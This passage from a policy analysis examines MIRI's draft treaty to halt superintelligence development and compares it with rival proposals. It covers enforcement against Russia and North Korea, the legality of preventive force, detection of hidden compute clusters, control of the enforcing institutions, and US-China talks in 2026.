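2. cyber operations to sabotage the project;
3. interception or seizure of the chips;
4. military attacks on the hardware or the buildings that support it.

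A party that used force would need credible evidence, and the action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The party would have to announce what it was attacking and under what conditions it would stop. It could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. In return, the other parties would promise not to treat the action as aggression or retaliate for it.

These are sensible restrictions, but the draft leaves the decision to the state that wants to attack. An air strike needs no prior consent from Washington or Beijing, even though an inspection needs it from both. The two governments would review the strike afterwards, but because their council decides by consensus, either could presumably block a finding against itself.

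The threshold for protective actions is also low. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, and its ban on training starts at a twentieth of the computing power used for GPT-4. A state could therefore face protective actions for training a fairly ordinary model. The proportionality requirement ought to rule out bombing in such a case, but the attacker would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

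An alternative version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same limits and protective actions but a different council. The council's 15 members would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and would decide most matters by majority. Russia would have a seat, which is a problem if it counts as a rogue state, but no veto. A majority of 15 governments would also judge an American or Chinese attack more convincingly than the attacker could.

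### How a norm reaches a government that rejects it

Most of the draft's pressure on non-parties would come before any use of force, and much of it would work through the people and companies those states depend on. A government that rejects a norm still needs suppliers, banks and researchers, who may accept the norm or at least fear the penalties for breaking it.

The agreement would most clearly affect suppliers. The Mumbai drug company could send servers to Russia because India did not treat the trade as a serious offence. If India joined, it would have to forbid such exports and register any cluster the company claimed to own. Some dealers would still take the risk, but they would charge more and could handle fewer chips at a time.

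A bank that processes payments for a sanctioned project may lose its access to dollars, which is worth far more to it than one customer, so it tends to refuse business that merely looks suspicious. This kind of pressure has worked on North Korea's bankers almost everywhere except in China and Russia.

A norm might work best on researchers. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Most of them want a legal career and the freedom to travel. MIRI proposes that governments arrest people who cross its red lines, even if they move to a country outside the treaty to do it, and pay former AI developers to work on safer subjects. The second idea has a good precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 gave Soviet weapons scientists civilian work so that they would not sell their skills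 abroad. But neither measure would do much about the competent developers who already live in Russia and work for Sberbank or Yandex.

A norm can restrain a state outside a treaty if that state cares about its reputation. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, yet it has used hardly any since 1991. But in 2024 it sent such mines to Ukraine, so even a fairly strong norm may give way when a war makes the weapon useful. North Korea has little reputation left to lose, so a norm would restrain it mainly by making countries such as Kazakhstan or Malaysia more reluctant to help it.

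### Two rival designs

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose denying rogue states AI chips without asking the leading countries to halt AI development. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Instead, they expect the superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them lasting dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

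Threats may not deter what they call "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, so the second part of the plan is to limit what such actors can do. It has three elements:

- *Compute security* treats AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each buyer, officials would check that the chips were still there, and a chip that crossed the wrong border could disable itself.
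- *Information security* protects the parameters of advanced models from thieves and insiders. It includes an international ban on releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist.
- *AI security* covers the models that companies offer to the public, with filters, identity checks and government tests.

The plan needs less agreement than MIRI's, since the United States and China can both want to keep chips from terrorists while remaining rivals. The leading AI states would also keep advancing ahead of any rogue state, though each leaked model would be more dangerous than the last. However, the plan's categories fit the three states badly. Russia is neither a small pariah state nor a leader in AI. North Korea is small, but its hackers are among the best in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues propose defences strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorists, but not the most capable governments.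 They consider complete protection against those governments implausible, partly because AI companies would have to dismiss many of their foreign researchers.

Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would set safety standards for large training runs, and only countries that met them could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. The agreement is modeled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports conditional on inspections. A country that lost access could regain it by complying.

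Only five chip-supplying governments would need to actively participate in the agreement: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks they would take part because they would not want to regulate their own companies while selling chips to "compute havens", the AI equivalent of tax havens. The agreement could begin with a register of chips based on reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Random audits and security features on the chips would follow, and the import condition would come last.

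| | MIRI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Halt | Continue, under threat of sabotage | Continue, under regulation |
| Who has to cooperate first | United States and China | United States and China, as rivals with a shared interest | Five suppliers, probably without China |
| Main penalty for outsiders | No chips or tools, then sanctions, sabotage or force | No chips or advanced models | No advanced chips until they comply |

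Belfield's design would be the easiest to start, because it builds on export controls that already exist. But it is now out of date in one respect, because a chip agreement without China would leave out a supplier that could equip North Korea from about 1 percent of a year's production. In 2024, Belfield could reasonably write that an independent Chinese supply chain was "years if not decades away". Belfield also acknowledges that countries could resent the agreement for again dividing the world into those who may have a technology and those who may not, an old complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

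### Force against nuclear-armed states

Russia and North Korea both have nuclear weapons, and North Korean artillery can reach Seoul. A threat to bomb their data centres works only if they believe it. They have good reason to doubt it, since nobody attacked North Korea's nuclear programme even when it was small. A threat they don't believe may be worse than none, because they may defy it and leave the coalition to choose between war and a public retreat.

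MIRI's best answer is that leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept much greater risks to stop it, and a limited strike could seem the safer choice even against a nuclear power. The target would have little to gain from starting a nuclear war over the loss of a building. Russia did not use nuclear weapons when Ukrainian drones hit its data centres in October 2026, although the two countries were already at war.

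This answer depends on both sides agreeing about the danger. A government that keeps building superintelligence presumably does not expect to die from it, so it would see the strike as an ordinary attack on its territory. Covert sabotage avoids some of this risk. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so an attacker could make one fail without leaving obvious signs. But the attacker first needs access to the computers. The United States reportedly tried to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme as Stuxnet had sabotaged Iran's, but failed because it could not reach the isolated computers. Against these two states, the coalition would have to rely mostly on denying them chips.

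### Whether preventive force would be legal

The UN Charter bans states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend self-defence to an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer extend it to a danger that may appear in a few years. A training run is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

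The draft cites the right of self-defence and argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. It also lists precedents, including the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states have sometimes used force against weapons programmes, but not that doing so was legal. The parties also cannot settle the legal question by promising each other not to call an attack aggression, because the treaty would not bind a target that had not signed it.

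A stronger defence is that the Security Council may act against any "threat to the peace", even if no attack is imminent. If most governments came to see superintelligence as such a threat, the Council could authorise force without stretching the right of self-defence. But Russia could veto action against itself or North Korea, so this route is least likely to work in the cases where the coalition would need it most. The draft's chip embargo doesn't need the Council's approval, since governments are generally free to restrict their companies' exports.

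### Great powers that protect their clients

Russia shut down the UN panel on North Korean sanctions when it needed North Korean artillery shells, and China has its own reasons to keep North Korea from collapsing. Under MIRI's draft treaty, either Beijing or Washington could veto an inspection in any friendly member state. The promise not to retaliate would be hardest to keep if the United States attacked a state that China protected.

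The best reply is that superintelligence would threaten the patron as well as its enemies. China might tolerate a North Korean bomb aimed at other people, but it has no reason to tolerate a North Korean AI that nobody can control. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed, out of self-interest. This reply is fairly convincing for a project that is obviously close to superintelligence, but much less so for a few thousand smuggled chips, which a patron can dismiss as a minor violation until it is too late.

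### Finding a hidden cluster

Detection gets harder as clusters get smaller. The last column of the table gives MIRI's judgement.

| H100s | Electricity | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 kilowatts | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | Easy |

The draft therefore cannot enforce its ban on a non-party. A state with 1,000 H100s in an ordinary warehouse could exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a month, and the coalition might never know. Satellites can easily detect only large undeclared data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues make the claim about undeclared data centres in general. MIRI itself rates satellites as only somewhat useful for finding 1,000 chips and does not rely on them to find 100.

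In MIRI's favour, the ban starts at training runs far smaller than those likely to be dangerous with today's methods. To reach 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a state with 10,000 H100s would have to hide them for four years, during which intelligence agencies could notice its engineers, suppliers or electricity use. A smaller cluster would be easier to hide but would have to stay hidden for decades. This is a good reply as long as training methods improve slowly. If each FLOP soon achieves ten times as much, 1,000 chips could do in four years what would now take them forty.

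### Who would control the enforcers

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate that Manheim also took part in, thinks a global halt is unlikely and would be harmful if it happened. Belrose objects partly on the grounds that the institutions needed to enforce it would increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny, which Belrose considers an existential danger itself.

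The draft partly supports this worry. The United States and China would appoint the head of the technical agency, could veto its decisions, and could amend the agreement for all members if they both agreed. The draft also allows for chips that their council could switch off remotely in any member state if it could not verify what the chips were doing. The agreement would have no end date. A state that left would have to give up its large clusters within 12 months and could still face military action afterwards.

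MIRI replies that the present course is worse. If nobody intervenes, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and one to ten people might control it. If it obeyed them, they could have more power than any government has ever had. A halt would leave time to design better institutions, and governments could limit abuse through shared control, narrow powers and public reporting.

This is a serious reply, but it justifies some form of international control, not control by two governments. The 15-member council in the alternative version would be slower and harder to manage, but also harder for any one country to capture. Concentrated power would also weaken enforcement, because governments that feared an American or Chinese off switch would have a defensible reason to stay outside. The coalition would find it much harder to isolate North Korea if it had also driven away Brazil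 or India.

### Talks between the United States and China in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement MIRI needs most, moved slightly closer in 2026. In July, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described them as drifting apart. By mid-September, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That week, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each side still saw the other as the problem.

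The meeting produced a plan for regular talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The United States and China also agreed to set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected the competition to continue.

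This resembles the early steps in MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, in which the two countries first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. They then set up secure channels and tell each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. MIRI admits that the full agreement lacks political will, but argues that policies often lack it until a crisis suddenly creates it.

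The announced agenda covers the risks and benefits of AI, which falls far short of limits on training or a joint embargo on third countries. American chip policy also still conflicts with MIRI's plan, which needs China as a partner in keeping AI chips from Iran, North Korea and Russia. US export rules put China in Country Group D:5 with all three.
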